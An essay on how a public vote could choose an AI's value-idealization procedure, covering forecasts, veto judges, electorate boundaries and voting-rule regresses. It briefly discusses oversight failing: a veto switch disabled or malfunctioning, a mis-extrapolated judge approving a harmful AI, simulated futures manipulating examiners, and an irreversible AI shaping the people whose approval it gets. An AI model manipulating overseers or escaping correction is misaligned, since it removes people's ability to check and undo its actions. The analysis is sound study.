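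Yudkowsky questioned whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thought something about even a good future was bound to horrify us. He imagined a judge who learns that the AI would let infants develop into minds quite unlike human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads some wise-sounding philosophy defending the policy, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect that outcome, but he also did not expect to answer ten such questions correctly.

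Suppose 10 of every 100 results would be disasters, and the judge stops nine of them. The judge also stops 45 of the 90 good results because they look repellent. Of the 46 results that go ahead, one is a disaster, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but half of the good results are lost. That loss matters less if "stop" only means trying again. However, Arbital warns against a project that takes a dozen tries at defining an extrapolation, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

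Procedures A and B already give living people a veto after the vote. A forecast before the vote would do more by letting them compare all four results and pick one. It would also make B and D nearly the same, because if the public adopted D after seeing an accurate forecast of its result, living people would have checked that result.

A veto might also fail when it is needed. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg discusses giving an off switch to a judge who is an extrapolated version of a real person. The switch might malfunction, or reckless people might remove it. Even careful people might disable it if it kept stopping the AI and they feared a rival was about to launch something worse. The same hidden mistake could also affect both the judge and the procedure it is checking. In Cederborg's example, designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so when they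 try to extrapolate a man called Steve, they get a mind that is not quite his. That mind knows this, feels uneasy about overruling a human project, and approves an AI that will hurt Steve.

A living judge would avoid that error, but people could still switch the veto off or rely on it too much. Cederborg does not object to having a judge, but he does object to relying on one. He compares the veto to a seatbelt, which makes drivers less safe if they think it protects them against everything.

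### Voting for present values under another name

Voters who know the result of each procedure can ignore how the procedures work and vote for the result they already like. Suppose forecasts put the results of three procedures at distances of 1, 5 and 9 from people's present values, and most voters want to stay as close as possible. They would choose the procedure at 1, or one at 0.2 if the drafter added it. The more procedures the drafter adds that are closer still, the less idealization would change people's values. Voters would also rank the procedures by their results, so any majority cycle among the results would also be a cycle among the procedures, as Riker argued about rules in general.

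The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why people might agree more easily when they cannot predict how the results will affect them in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a long series of later decisions without knowing when they will be on the winning side. That person has no reason to want a rule that favours one group, so they look for one that works well on average. People may still disagree about how a rule would work, but they can discuss it as players discuss the rules before a game. Later writers call this uncertainty about one's own position a *veil of uncertainty*.

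Buchanan and Tullock list what it would take for a self-interested person to support a partisan rule instead:

1. The person can predict which issues will come up.
2. They can predict how the best general rule would settle some of them.
3. They expect to dislike those decisions.
4. Another rule would settle the same issues more to their liking.
5. What they gain there outweighs what they lose elsewhere.
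6. Everyone can agree to adopt that other rule.

A detailed forecast of every procedure's results would give voters most of the information they need for the first five conditions. Buchanan and Tullock rely on the last condition to block partisan rules, because they assume that a constitution needs unanimous consent. A ratification vote needs only a majority, so it would lack that protection.

They also concede that their argument has little relevance to a society split into groups with predictable coalitions, one of which is clearly stronger. Voters may be able to guess who will gain even without a forecast. Devout people, for example, might suspect that more knowledge would weaken everybody's faith, or expect it to convert everyone else. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building an AI to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. He says he would rather they expected Islam to triumph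 than discovered that everyone would end up an atheist, so that they were not tempted to meddle. Secrecy would make agreement easier here, but only because people would expect the opposite of what they would get.

The philosopher John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asking which principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they do not know their class, their talents or even what they value in life. Withholding a forecast cannot put real voters in that position, because they still know their own values. Rawls also thought that people behind the veil should not agree to terms they might be unable to honour once they learned who they were. If the public adopted B without a forecast and then learned that B would forbid something sacred to many of them, they might well refuse to accept it. That is a reason to tell voters at least about the results they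 would find hardest to accept.

### Who makes the forecast

The company that builds the AI may be the only one able to forecast what the AI would conclude. The company could make each forecast in several defensible ways and publish the version it liked best. Voters could never check most of the forecasts against actual results, since at most one of the four procedures would run.

Whether voters see the predicted results first could decide the vote even if the ballot wording were neutral. In the running example, A beats B by 69% to 31%. If an unflattering forecast of A persuaded 20% of the public to rank B above A, B would beat A by 51% to 49%. B already beats C and D, so it would become the Condorcet winner.

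An honest forecast could mislead voters too, especially if the result were at a great *distance* in Yudkowsky's sense, meaning that it would be hard for them to understand now. A leaflet could include the conclusion but not the years of argument behind it, so voters would see only the part most likely to repel them.

Voters' disgust at a predicted result is still some evidence against it, because a disaster would repel them too. If forecasters could answer every complaint by saying that voters had not yet thought long enough, they would never have to admit a fault. The idealized people's approval would not settle the matter either, since Carlsmith's egoists also approve of the novel that changed them.

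To forecast what the assembly in Procedure C would conclude after decades of debate, an AI would have to model its members, which is what many of C's supporters object to. If the members later read the forecast, they might follow it or deliberately defy it. Arbital also mentions the danger that a simulated future could contain material that manipulates whoever examines it closely.

### What survey respondents accepted

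Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) came close to testing the disclosure of predicted results in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*. They surveyed about 1,000 US workers online about ways for a society to settle moral disagreements, then told them to assume the result would go against their own views.

The first survey covered seven mechanisms: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that each produces good social policy, in four scenarios that Hobbhahn and Landgrebe describe.

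| Scenario | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No setting described | Positive for all seven mechanisms |
| A future society of brilliant, educated and well-meaning people | Higher |
| The same society reaches the opposite of the respondent's moral view | Lower than when the result was unknown |
| The same society reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion | Lower still, but positive for all except friends and family |

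Most of these respondents had strong views on abortion. About 20% strongly agreed that it is immoral early in pregnancy, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. Even so, they tended to accept a process that went against their views.

Most respondents also expected the mechanisms to move policy a little towards their own view, but people on opposite sides of a yes-or-no question cannot both be right. The more someone expected this shift, the more they tended to approve of the mechanism, although every correlation was below 0.5. Some of the support in a vote without forecasts might therefore come from people hoping for a change that a forecast would show to be unlikely. Showing voters the forecast would make their support better informed, but would probably also reduce it.

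In a second survey designed to challenge the finding, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that changing the wording of the answers made little difference. Agreement fell when the people making the decisions had different moral or political views from the respondent, and when the question reminded respondents that people have flaws. It fell much further when benevolent AIs replaced the benevolent humans of the future society, although their intelligence, education and intentions were described in nearly the same way. If this larger drop carried over to a ratification vote, it would help C against the other three procedures, which all rely on an AI's model of what people would think.

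The third survey asked another 1,000 Americans how companies should instruct a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker, all of them much more intelligent than people. Respondents rated five sets of instructions:

- whatever the company that made the AI wants;
- what a wide range of people say they prefer when the AI asks them;
- the values of the people using the AI;
- what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think;
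- whatever the AI believes would have the best outcome for society.

The company's wishes did very badly, while users' own values did well except in the case of the government adviser. The best outcome for society did well throughout. The researchers took this as a sign that people may accept AI that reflects on values instead of copying them. But few people would object to "the best societal outcome", and the phrase doesn't say how the AI decides what is best, which a procedure has to specify. The instruction closest to procedure A is the one about users thinking for a very long time.

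The researchers had to rewrite this survey repeatedly before people understood it. In each of the first four trial runs, the answers showed that participants had misunderstood what kind of AI the questions described. A ballot on idealization procedures would be harder to understand, and its drafter might not test it as thoroughly.

None of the surveys was a vote. Respondents rated a list that the researchers had written, their answers had no consequences for them, and the first sample did not represent the country. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe acknowledge that acquiescence bias may have raised the ratings. An average rating can also be positive when most respondents disagree. If 40% strongly agree (2 points) and 60% mildly disagree (minus 1 point), the average is 0.2, but the proposal would lose a vote. The ratings also don't show which mechanism someone would choose if they approve of nearly all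 of them.

Newer surveys mostly ask about AI in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026. That share had barely changed since late 2024, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If party loyalty can move trust that quickly, the drop for AI decision-makers in 2022 may be a poor guide to a later vote. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sorted 40,960 people from 24 country samples into eleven groups by their broader values. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them. These respondents were not asked about idealization.

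### Showing part of the result

Publishing ranges would be a compromise between showing voters a full forecast and showing them nothing. It would leave voters less sure which procedure suits them and so preserve some of Buchanan and Tullock's uncertainty. But the forecaster could still influence the vote by choosing how wide a range to publish. Suppose the best estimate is that procedure B would devote 40% of the world's resources to animals, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve. If the true figure has a 50% chance of lying between 30% and 50%, it has a 90% chance of lying between about 16% and 64%. A voter who could not accept more than 60% might support B after seeing the narrower range and oppose it after seeing the wider one, although both describe the same forecast. A rule fixing one probability level for all procedures would prevent this, but overconfidence about a favoured procedure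 would still narrow its range and could win it votes.

Forecasters could instead disclose only worst cases, such as a substantial risk of extinction or of permanent rule by a small group. This would keep most of the benefit of a last judge while revealing little about ordinary moral disputes. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that an extrapolation should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The public, or a body acting for it, would have to settle the list of worst cases before seeing any forecasts. Otherwise, people could add whatever they disliked about a rival procedure. Even an honest list could contain present prejudices, just as Americans in 1800 might have listed interracial marriage.

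A third design would show voters the results of each procedure on test questions that are no longer in dispute. For example, designers could apply a procedure to the recorded views of Americans in 1800 and check whether the resulting views opposed slavery. Voters would learn something about how the procedure works without learning what it would do to their own values. But they would be judging it by present values, and designers who knew the test questions could adjust a procedure until it passed.

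The drafter can also influence the vote by choosing which questions to publish. Suppose procedures A and B give different answers to two questions, and people vote for the procedure whose published answer they share. On the first question, only the 40% bloc agrees with A, so B wins by 60% to 40% if the drafter publishes only that question. On the second, the 29% bloc agrees with A as well, so A wins by 69% to 31% if the drafter publishes only that one. Drawing questions at random from a large public pool would make it harder for the drafter to steer the result.

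Test questions may also suit voters who find it hard to put into words what they want. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two observed choices predicted people's preferences as well as a prompt they had written themselves. Participants often picked the less accurate of the two methods, so asking voters which kind of information they want may not reveal which kind would help them. But the experiment measured existing preferences, so it cannot show whether people would recognise a good way of changing them.

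Disclosure could also continue after the vote. An early response to Yudkowsky, *SIAI CV critique*, preferred continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity to computing one final answer in advance. Under A or B, the AI could report each stage of its extrapolation and wait for approval before going on. People would then see some of the reasoning that a leaflet has to leave out, and each change would be small enough to explain. They could also stop the process at any stage, as soon as it reached a conclusion they disliked.

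## Who is entitled to vote

The shares in the running example (40%, 31% and 29%) describe one electorate. If different people voted on the same menu, the shares would change, and the winner might too. Suppose the drafter doubles the electorate, perhaps by adding a second country, and the new voters split 10%, 59% and 31% among the three blocs.

| | Original electorate | Enlarged electorate |
|---|---|---|
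| Rank A first | 40% | 25% |
| Rank B first | 31% | 45% |
| Rank C first | 29% | 30% |
| A against B | A wins 69–31 | A wins 55–45 |
| B against C | B wins 71–29 | B wins 70–30 |
| C against A | C wins 60–40 | C wins 75–25 |
| Winner under plurality | A | B |
| Winner under ranked pairs | A | B |

The same option still wins each head-to-head vote, so a series of pairwise votes would have the same result as before. But ranked pairs also depends on the size of the majorities. A's wins over B and D are now the smallest, and each would complete a cycle, so the rule skips them and A falls from first place to last.

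With three blocs that rank the procedures like this, ranked pairs always elects the favourite of the largest bloc. A drafter who wants B could therefore get the same result by excluding a quarter of A's supporters. Of every 100 original voters, that would leave 30 for A, 31 for B and 29 for C.

### A vote cannot choose its own voters

The public cannot decide who votes until someone decides who the public is. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings made this point in 1956, and the political scientist Frederick Whelan named it the *boundary problem* in 1983. A vote on who may vote needs its own electorate, choosing that electorate takes another vote, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and cannot settle who belongs to the group.

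In practice, the people who already have the vote usually decide who is entitled to it. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of women in the United States and other countries, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies to Whelan that the regress ends once everybody is included. He also denies that people need to vote on whose interests a decision affects. The answer depends on what people's interests are and what the decision would do to them, and a good theory could supply it. His reply helps less with idealization procedures, because voters disagree about what is in people's interests, and the procedures are supposed to help them find out. It is also unclear whether "everybody" includes children, animals or digital minds.

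### Citizens of existing states

The easiest solution is to use electorates that already exist. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues for this in three steps. Democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real chance to influence decisions. Equality depends on solidarity, because people have to listen to one another, sometimes give way, and pay for policies that help those who are worse off. The territorial state is the main place where people have both equality and solidarity, so its borders should define the electorate.

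Arrhenius uses an imaginary nuclear test to object to treating existing states as the right electorates. The US government can hold the test over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. The government calls a referendum, and Americans choose the border. If existing states are the right electorates, this decision is perfectly democratic. The citizens of a country that builds a powerful AI could similarly choose a procedure that extrapolates only their own values.

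Song's argument is also about people who govern themselves together for decades. A single ballot needs less solidarity than a welfare state, although the losers would still have to accept a result they might never be able to reverse.

### Everyone the decision affects

Another view is that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should be entitled to vote on it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects this view with the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all.

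Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody may know whom a decision affects until after the vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) gives a simple example in which one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those actually affected may vote, the result determines who was entitled to vote. Goodin would therefore give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepted that, in principle, this gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

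Lagerspetz objects that the principle was meant to limit who can vote but now excludes no one. A million people with nothing at stake could also outvote a thousand whose lives depend on the result. Goodin thought the million would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and opinions about how other people should live. This objection has less force against a vote on the goals of a very powerful AI, because almost everyone would be affected.

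Unequal stakes are a bigger problem. If people get a vote because a decision affects them, those it affects more should arguably get more votes. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend this view in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*. A 20-year-old could claim more votes than an 80-year-old because they would probably live under the chosen procedure for much longer. But people have used similar reasoning to defend giving the rich more votes. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland that gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and says that supporters of such systems argued partly that public decisions affected the rich more.

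He adds that weighting votes by stakes requires agreement on which interests count, how much each option would affect them, and how to balance them fairly. In a ratification vote, people would disagree about all of these. A drafter who supplied the estimates would also set the voters' weights.

### Everyone the decision coerces

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, bases the right to vote on coercion. He argues that a state may coerce people only if they have a real opportunity to help decide how it does so. He also argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with police dogs, fences, detention and deportation. He concludes that foreigners are entitled to a say in those controls, and that the democratic public has no boundary in principle.

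In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), the philosopher David Miller argues that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. Closing off one option need not undermine someone's control over their own life if they still have enough good ones. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant, and Peter is still autonomous. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going there. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but Jane has clearly coerced him.

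Under Abizadeh's principle, everyone would have a claim to vote if an AI could force its conclusions on the whole world. David Miller's distinction could lead to a much smaller electorate. If the AI only stopped people from building dangerous weapons, for example, and left them plenty of other options, its supporters could argue that it was merely preventing harm. Yudkowsky's proposal makes prevention easier to justify than other kinds of action, so this might describe much of what an AI did under B or D. A drafter who wanted a small electorate would have a reason to describe the AI this way.

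Ben Saunders suggests in *Defining the demos* that any group may run its own affairs as long as it does not harm outsiders, and that democracy requires a wider electorate only if the group cannot avoid harming them. This rule would suit an AI that a single city used to manage its buses. But nobody could credibly promise that a superintelligence following one country's idealized values would leave everyone else unharmed, so the rule would probably also require a very wide vote.

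### Those who cannot vote

The people who vote on a procedure can differ from the people whose values it extrapolates. One country could vote for a procedure that extrapolates the values of all humanity. All the world's adults could vote for one that also includes infants, or for one that leaves out violent criminals.

In Baum's terms, designers decide whose values count (*standing*), how to measure those values (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*). He argues that designers can't simply leave these decisions to the AI, because the way it decides depends on how they set it up.

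A ratification vote could give the public some control over these decisions within a procedure. For example, the menu could include one version of B that gives animals standing and another that doesn't. But somebody has to make the same three decisions about the ballot itself before anyone votes, and whether they have the authority to make them is a separate problem.

Children are the most familiar case. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15. Their parents can vote with them in mind, but young people often disagree with their elders. Under procedure A, an AI could extrapolate an infant's values by modelling the adult that infant might become. But it would have to choose an upbringing for the modelled child, and that choice could determine the values.

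Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Someone could speak for them, but Lagerspetz does not count this as participation, because unborn people cannot authorize a representative. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that present people cannot affect those who live several generations later, so the all-affected principle doesn't have to include them. It is harder to exclude them under the coercion principle, because people born in two centuries might have to obey the AI, regardless of how the vote affected which people were born.

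If future people have no standing, their fate depends on how much present people care about them, and estimates of that concern vary with the method of measurement. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value later gains and losses. The annual discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing.

Animals cannot cast a ballot, but an AI could observe their behaviour or scan their brains. Its designers would still have to guess what the results mean, since nobody knows what it is like to be a cow. Idealizing an animal's values is also difficult, because a cow that knew far more and reasoned far better might have little in common with actual cows. People could instead represent animals, but someone would have to choose those people. Leaving animals out could be disastrous for them. Baum imagines farm robots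 that learn their values only from humans and continue the cruelty of factory farming, or make it worse.

People disagree about whether any AI has interests that deserve a vote, but digital minds would raise a problem that other voters don't, because their owners could copy them. In an electorate of 8 billion humans, a company that ran 9 billion copies of one system would have a majority. According to Baum, giving each copy a vote could let AIs control the result, but excluding them merely because they would win resembles how South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority under apartheid. Officials could close the electoral roll before announcing the vote, which would remove the incentive to make copies for it, but they would still have to decide how many votes to give existing copies.

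### Counting people or countries

A worldwide vote could count each person equally, count each country equally, or require a majority of both. In the United Nations General Assembly, India, with 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000, each have one vote. If a ratification vote worked this way, a Tuvaluan's ballot would carry more than 100,000 times the weight of an Indian's.

The choice of who is entitled to vote can reverse a large majority. Suppose the public votes only on A and B, and the 69% who prefer A are concentrated in one large country.

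| Country | Share of all voters | Prefer A | Prefer B | Country's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 60% | 51% | 9% | A |
| First small country | 20% | 9% | 11% | B |
| Second small country | 20% | 9% | 11% | B |
| Total | 100% | 69% | 31% | B wins 2–1 |

A wins if each person counts equally, and B wins if each country does. If a proposal needs a majority of both people and countries, neither passes and the fallback takes effect, which would suit a drafter who prefers the fallback. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to change its constitution. In November 2020, a proposal to make companies liable for human-rights abuses abroad won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

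In 1946, the mathematician and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise that weights each country's vote by the square root of its population. The large country would then have about 1.7 times the weight of each small one instead of three times, so the two small countries together would still elect B.

Baum notes that a strict rule of one vote per person can let a majority override minorities, and that the founders of the United States gave every state two senators to protect small states. But counting by country protects only minorities that have a country of their own, and a minority spread across many countries could lose in all of them.

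Counting by country also brings back the boundary problem, because somebody has to decide which places are countries. If the large country in the example split into three equal parts that voted the same way, A would win by three countries to two. The organizers would also have to decide before the vote whether Taiwan and Kosovo count as countries.

No organization has run a worldwide vote, and no worldwide electoral roll exists. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. National governments would probably have to run the vote on their own territory, and some of them do not hold free elections. If every person's vote counted equally, such a government could gain influence by inventing ballots. A fixed weight for each country would remove that incentive, but the government could still decide how its country voted by controlling the count.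 If some governments refused to take part, the organizers would have to either leave out their populations or let those governments block the vote.

Translation would also be difficult. Small changes to the wording of an English question may have shifted opinion in the polls before the EU referendum. This ballot would need hundreds of translations, many into languages with no standard word for "extrapolate".

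A random sample would be much easier to manage. With 10,000 people drawn from the whole world, the estimated share in each bloc would usually be accurate to within about one percentage point, which is close enough to detect a 60–40 majority. Organizers would still need a way to draw the sample without a complete list of the world's people. Almost everyone would also have no vote on a decision that affected them. Abizadeh leaves open whether representation can replace direct participation, so his principle might permit a sample. Even so, people who never had a ballot might not feel bound by the result.

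## Choosing the rule that chooses the rule

Even after it is settled who may vote, somebody has to decide how to count the ballots. The public could vote on that too, but it would need a rule for counting that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. Established democracies can mostly ignore this regress because they inherit a voting system and change it through that system's own procedures. A ratification vote would not inherit a voting system, and in the running example the counting rule decides the result.

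On the full menu, plurality elects A and Borda elects B. If the public instead votes on two procedures at a time in a fixed order, with C entering last, sincere voters elect C. People who care only about the result will rank these three rules by the procedures they elect.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Plurality (A) | Borda (B) | Fixed order (C) |
| 31% | Borda (B) | Fixed order (C) | Plurality (A) |
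| 29% | Fixed order (C) | Plurality (A) | Borda (B) |

As Riker argued, the cycle among the results reappears among the rules. Majorities prefer plurality to Borda, Borda to the fixed order, and the fixed order to plurality.

### Rules that select themselves

A rule *selects itself* if it wins when people use it to choose among several rules. Borda does not select itself here. For every 100 voters, it gives plurality 109 points, itself 102 and the fixed order 89, so it selects plurality, which elects A. Borda elected B only because D was an option, and none of these three rules elects D. If the drafter adds a rule that elects D, such as pairwise votes in the order A, B, C, D, Borda selects itself by 202 points to 178.

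Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which rules always select themselves. His theorem covers rules that always name one winner, treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first. He assumes that voters know one another's preferences and judge rules only by what they elect. If two rules elect the same option, voters may rank them in whichever order helps the rule under test. With three or more options, the only rule that selects itself for every set of rankings and against every finite list of rivals is dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

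The running example shows why most familiar rules do not always select themselves. Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff all become a simple majority vote when there are only two options, and a rule may face a single rival. If the rule elects A, 60% of the public will prefer a rival that elects C. If it elects B, 69% will prefer one that elects A, and if it elects C, 71% will prefer one that elects B. Koray covered the remaining rules by proving that any rule that always selects itself must meet the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options based only on how voters rank that pair.

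The test is very demanding because the rival rules can be absurd. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* gives an example with three voters and five options. The first two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda elects b by 9 points to a's 8. The rival rule lets the first voter decide, so it elects a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the two rules would select the one that makes the first voter a dictator.

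Koray and Slinko therefore suppose that a constitution bans some rules in advance. If it bans only rules that can elect a Pareto-dominated option such as D, and the permitted rivals are varied enough, two kinds of rule still select themselves. One is dictatorship, and the other elects whichever undominated option a particular voter likes least, which would be C if that voter came from the 40%. Other restrictions allow other rules, but someone has to write the restrictions. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) found that rule by two people can also keep itself in place under a related test in which ties favour the rule already in force.

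Even when a rule does select itself, other rules may also select themselves. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters rank four candidates. Borda, plurality, plurality with a runoff and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner each elect a different candidate. When the same voters choose among the four rules, each rule selects itself.

People may also care about a rule for its own sake. Someone whose favourite is C might still think it unfair to let C enter last. If just over 10% of the public moved plurality above the fixed order for this reason, plurality would beat both other rules and the cycle would end. Koray and Slinko expect that a realistic theory would have to combine such objections with voters' interest in the result.

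### Where the regress can stop

The regress does no harm if every rule leads to the same result after a few levels. Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita calculated how often that happens if voters care only about results and the same short list of rules is available at every level. They studied plurality, Borda and *anti-plurality*, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last. In a very large electorate whose voters rank three options at random, these rules do not all elect the same option about 46.5% of the time, but the regress can settle on one result about 98% of the time. This may require voters who are indifferent between two rules to rank them in a convenient order. The exceptions are deadlocks in which each rule elects a different option and also selects itself.

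Some lists of rules always settle, apart from exact ties. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) gives the example of Borda, instant-runoff and Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. With three options, these rules can never elect three different winners. Suppose they did. Black's rule and Borda would disagree, so there would have to be a Condorcet winner that Borda didn't elect. Instant-runoff must have eliminated that option first, since it would have won any final round, and then elected the third option over the Borda winner. The Borda winner would then lose to both other options, but Borda never elects such an option. Voters choosing among the three rules are therefore choosing between at most two results, and a majority vote between those two can decide.

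With this list, A is the final winner in the running example. Borda and Black's rule elect B, while instant-runoff elects A. The 69% who prefer A to B therefore rank instant-runoff first, and that majority is enough for it to win a vote on the rules held under either instant-runoff or Black's rule. It also wins under Borda, with 138 points, because neither rival can get more than 131.

The earlier list of plurality, Borda and the fixed order ends at C. Plurality and Borda both select plurality, which leads to A, while the fixed order selects itself if it again enters last, which leads to C. At the next level, the 60% who prefer C to A therefore want the fixed order to choose the rule, and all three rules select it if indifferent voters divide evenly. The regress settles with either list, but the drafter can decide whether it ends at A or C by choosing which list to use.

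### Thresholds that nobody can dislodge

Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000) studies a simpler rule, the number of votes needed to change the status quo. In the model, voters expect to face many proposals but don't yet know what they will be. Each voter has a fixed chance of favouring any given change, independently of the others, and prefers the threshold that will most often produce the result they want. A threshold is *self-stable* if no alternative could win enough votes under it to replace it. If all voters have the same chance of favouring change, simple majority rule is best for all of them and is the only self-stable threshold.

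Voters who differ in how likely they are to favour an amendment can produce a very different result. Suppose a council of five votes on amendments to an idealization procedure. Two members oppose every amendment, and the other three each favour any given amendment half the time.

| Votes needed | Three open members get their way | Two opponents get their way | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
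| 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | All five prefer 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | The two opponents, who prefer 4 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% | The three open members, who prefer 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 50% | 100% | Nobody |

If the threshold is three votes, a simple majority, the open members can lower it to two. The opponents can then raise it to four, which leaves the open members one vote short of lowering it again. Four is self-stable, but the council will never amend anything under it, which shows that a threshold can last because the people it harms can't remove it.

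Barbera and Jackson allow a constitution to have a second threshold for changing the first. If ordinary amendments need three votes and a change of threshold needs four, this council keeps simple majority rule. But it also keeps a threshold of two for amendments if changing that threshold takes three votes, so somebody still has to choose the starting thresholds. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that some societies have no self-stable threshold when the same one governs both kinds of decision.

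These results, like Shepsle's argument about why rules last, apply better to a body that meets repeatedly than to a single ratification vote. They could apply to the assembly in procedure C, which would need rules for decades of decisions.

### The founding paradox

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau observed that majority voting is a convention and presupposes that people agreed unanimously at least once. He also saw a deeper problem in founding a state. Good laws shape people who can appreciate good laws, but a new people must accept the laws before the laws have shaped anyone, so the effect, he wrote, would have to become the cause. People choosing an idealization procedure would face the same problem, since a good procedure is supposed to give them the judgment they need to choose it.

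Rousseau's answer was a *lawgiver*, an exceptional outsider who drafts laws that only a free vote of the people can enact. The lawgiver can't compel the people or explain his reasons in terms they understand, so he claims that the laws come from the gods. An AI developer drafting the options for a vote might likewise know far more than the voters and have trouble explaining its choices. But Rousseau admired Lycurgus for giving up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws, whereas the developer would probably still control the AI after the vote.

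The political theorist Bonnie Honig points out in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007) that the people must first decide whether the person offering them laws is a lawgiver or a charlatan, which takes the judgment they are supposed to lack. She also argues that this paradox continues after the founding. New people are always being born into a state or arriving in it, so the work of turning a crowd into a people that can govern itself never ends.

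Jürgen Habermas addressed the regress in *Constitutional Democracy* (2001), a reply to the legal theorist Frank Michelman. Michelman objected that a constitutional assembly cannot establish the legitimacy of the rules under which it first met, and that an earlier assembly would have had the same problem. Habermas answered that later generations can treat the constitution as a continuing project, using its principles to correct the founders' mistakes and extending its rights to people the founders left out. Honig replied that this assumes later generations will make progress and will see themselves as part of the same project.

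The US Constitution fits Habermas's account fairly well. The Articles of Confederation, which it replaced, required Congress and every state legislature to consent to any change. The 1787 convention changed this rule by proposing that the new constitution take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine of the thirteen approved it. All thirteen states had ratified by 1790, and later amendments abolished slavery and gave women the vote. People now judge the founding partly by what later generations were able to change.

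### When the result cannot be undone

Later correction would be impossible under D if the AI acted irreversibly, and the veto in A and B might be useless once the AI had acted. Later approval would also be weak evidence, because the AI might have shaped the people who gave it, much as Carlsmith's novel shapes its readers. A powerful AI might make a foolish settlement last as long as a wise one, whereas Rousseau thought that only wisdom could make a lawgiver's work last. Habermas's reply works best for C, whose assembly could spend decades revising its own rules, but only until the assembly hands its conclusions to an AI that cannot be stopped.

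Another reply is to start with a provisional rule and let people revise it. In the running example, the cycle among the rules would let majorities keep replacing one with another indefinitely. This need not be a disaster in ordinary politics, because the losers can hope to win next time. Here, the rule in force just before the launch would become effectively permanent, and whoever set the launch date could choose that rule. Organizers could hold two votes a year apart, allow the rule to change in between, and launch only if both votes elect the same procedure. This would keep some benefit of revision, but a switch from plurality to Borda would change the winner and leave the fallback in force.

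Supermajorities can end a cycle. The table shows which procedures would be safe from replacement by any other on the menu.

| Share needed to replace a procedure | Procedures that would be safe |
|---|---|
| More than half | None |
| Two-thirds | A |
| 70% | A and B |
| 75% | A, B and C |

With four options, no cycle can have more than 75% support at every step, because a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most three of the four steps. But the threshold favours some procedures over others. The 60% who prefer C to A would have good reason to resist a two-thirds rule, and the public would need another rule to settle that dispute.

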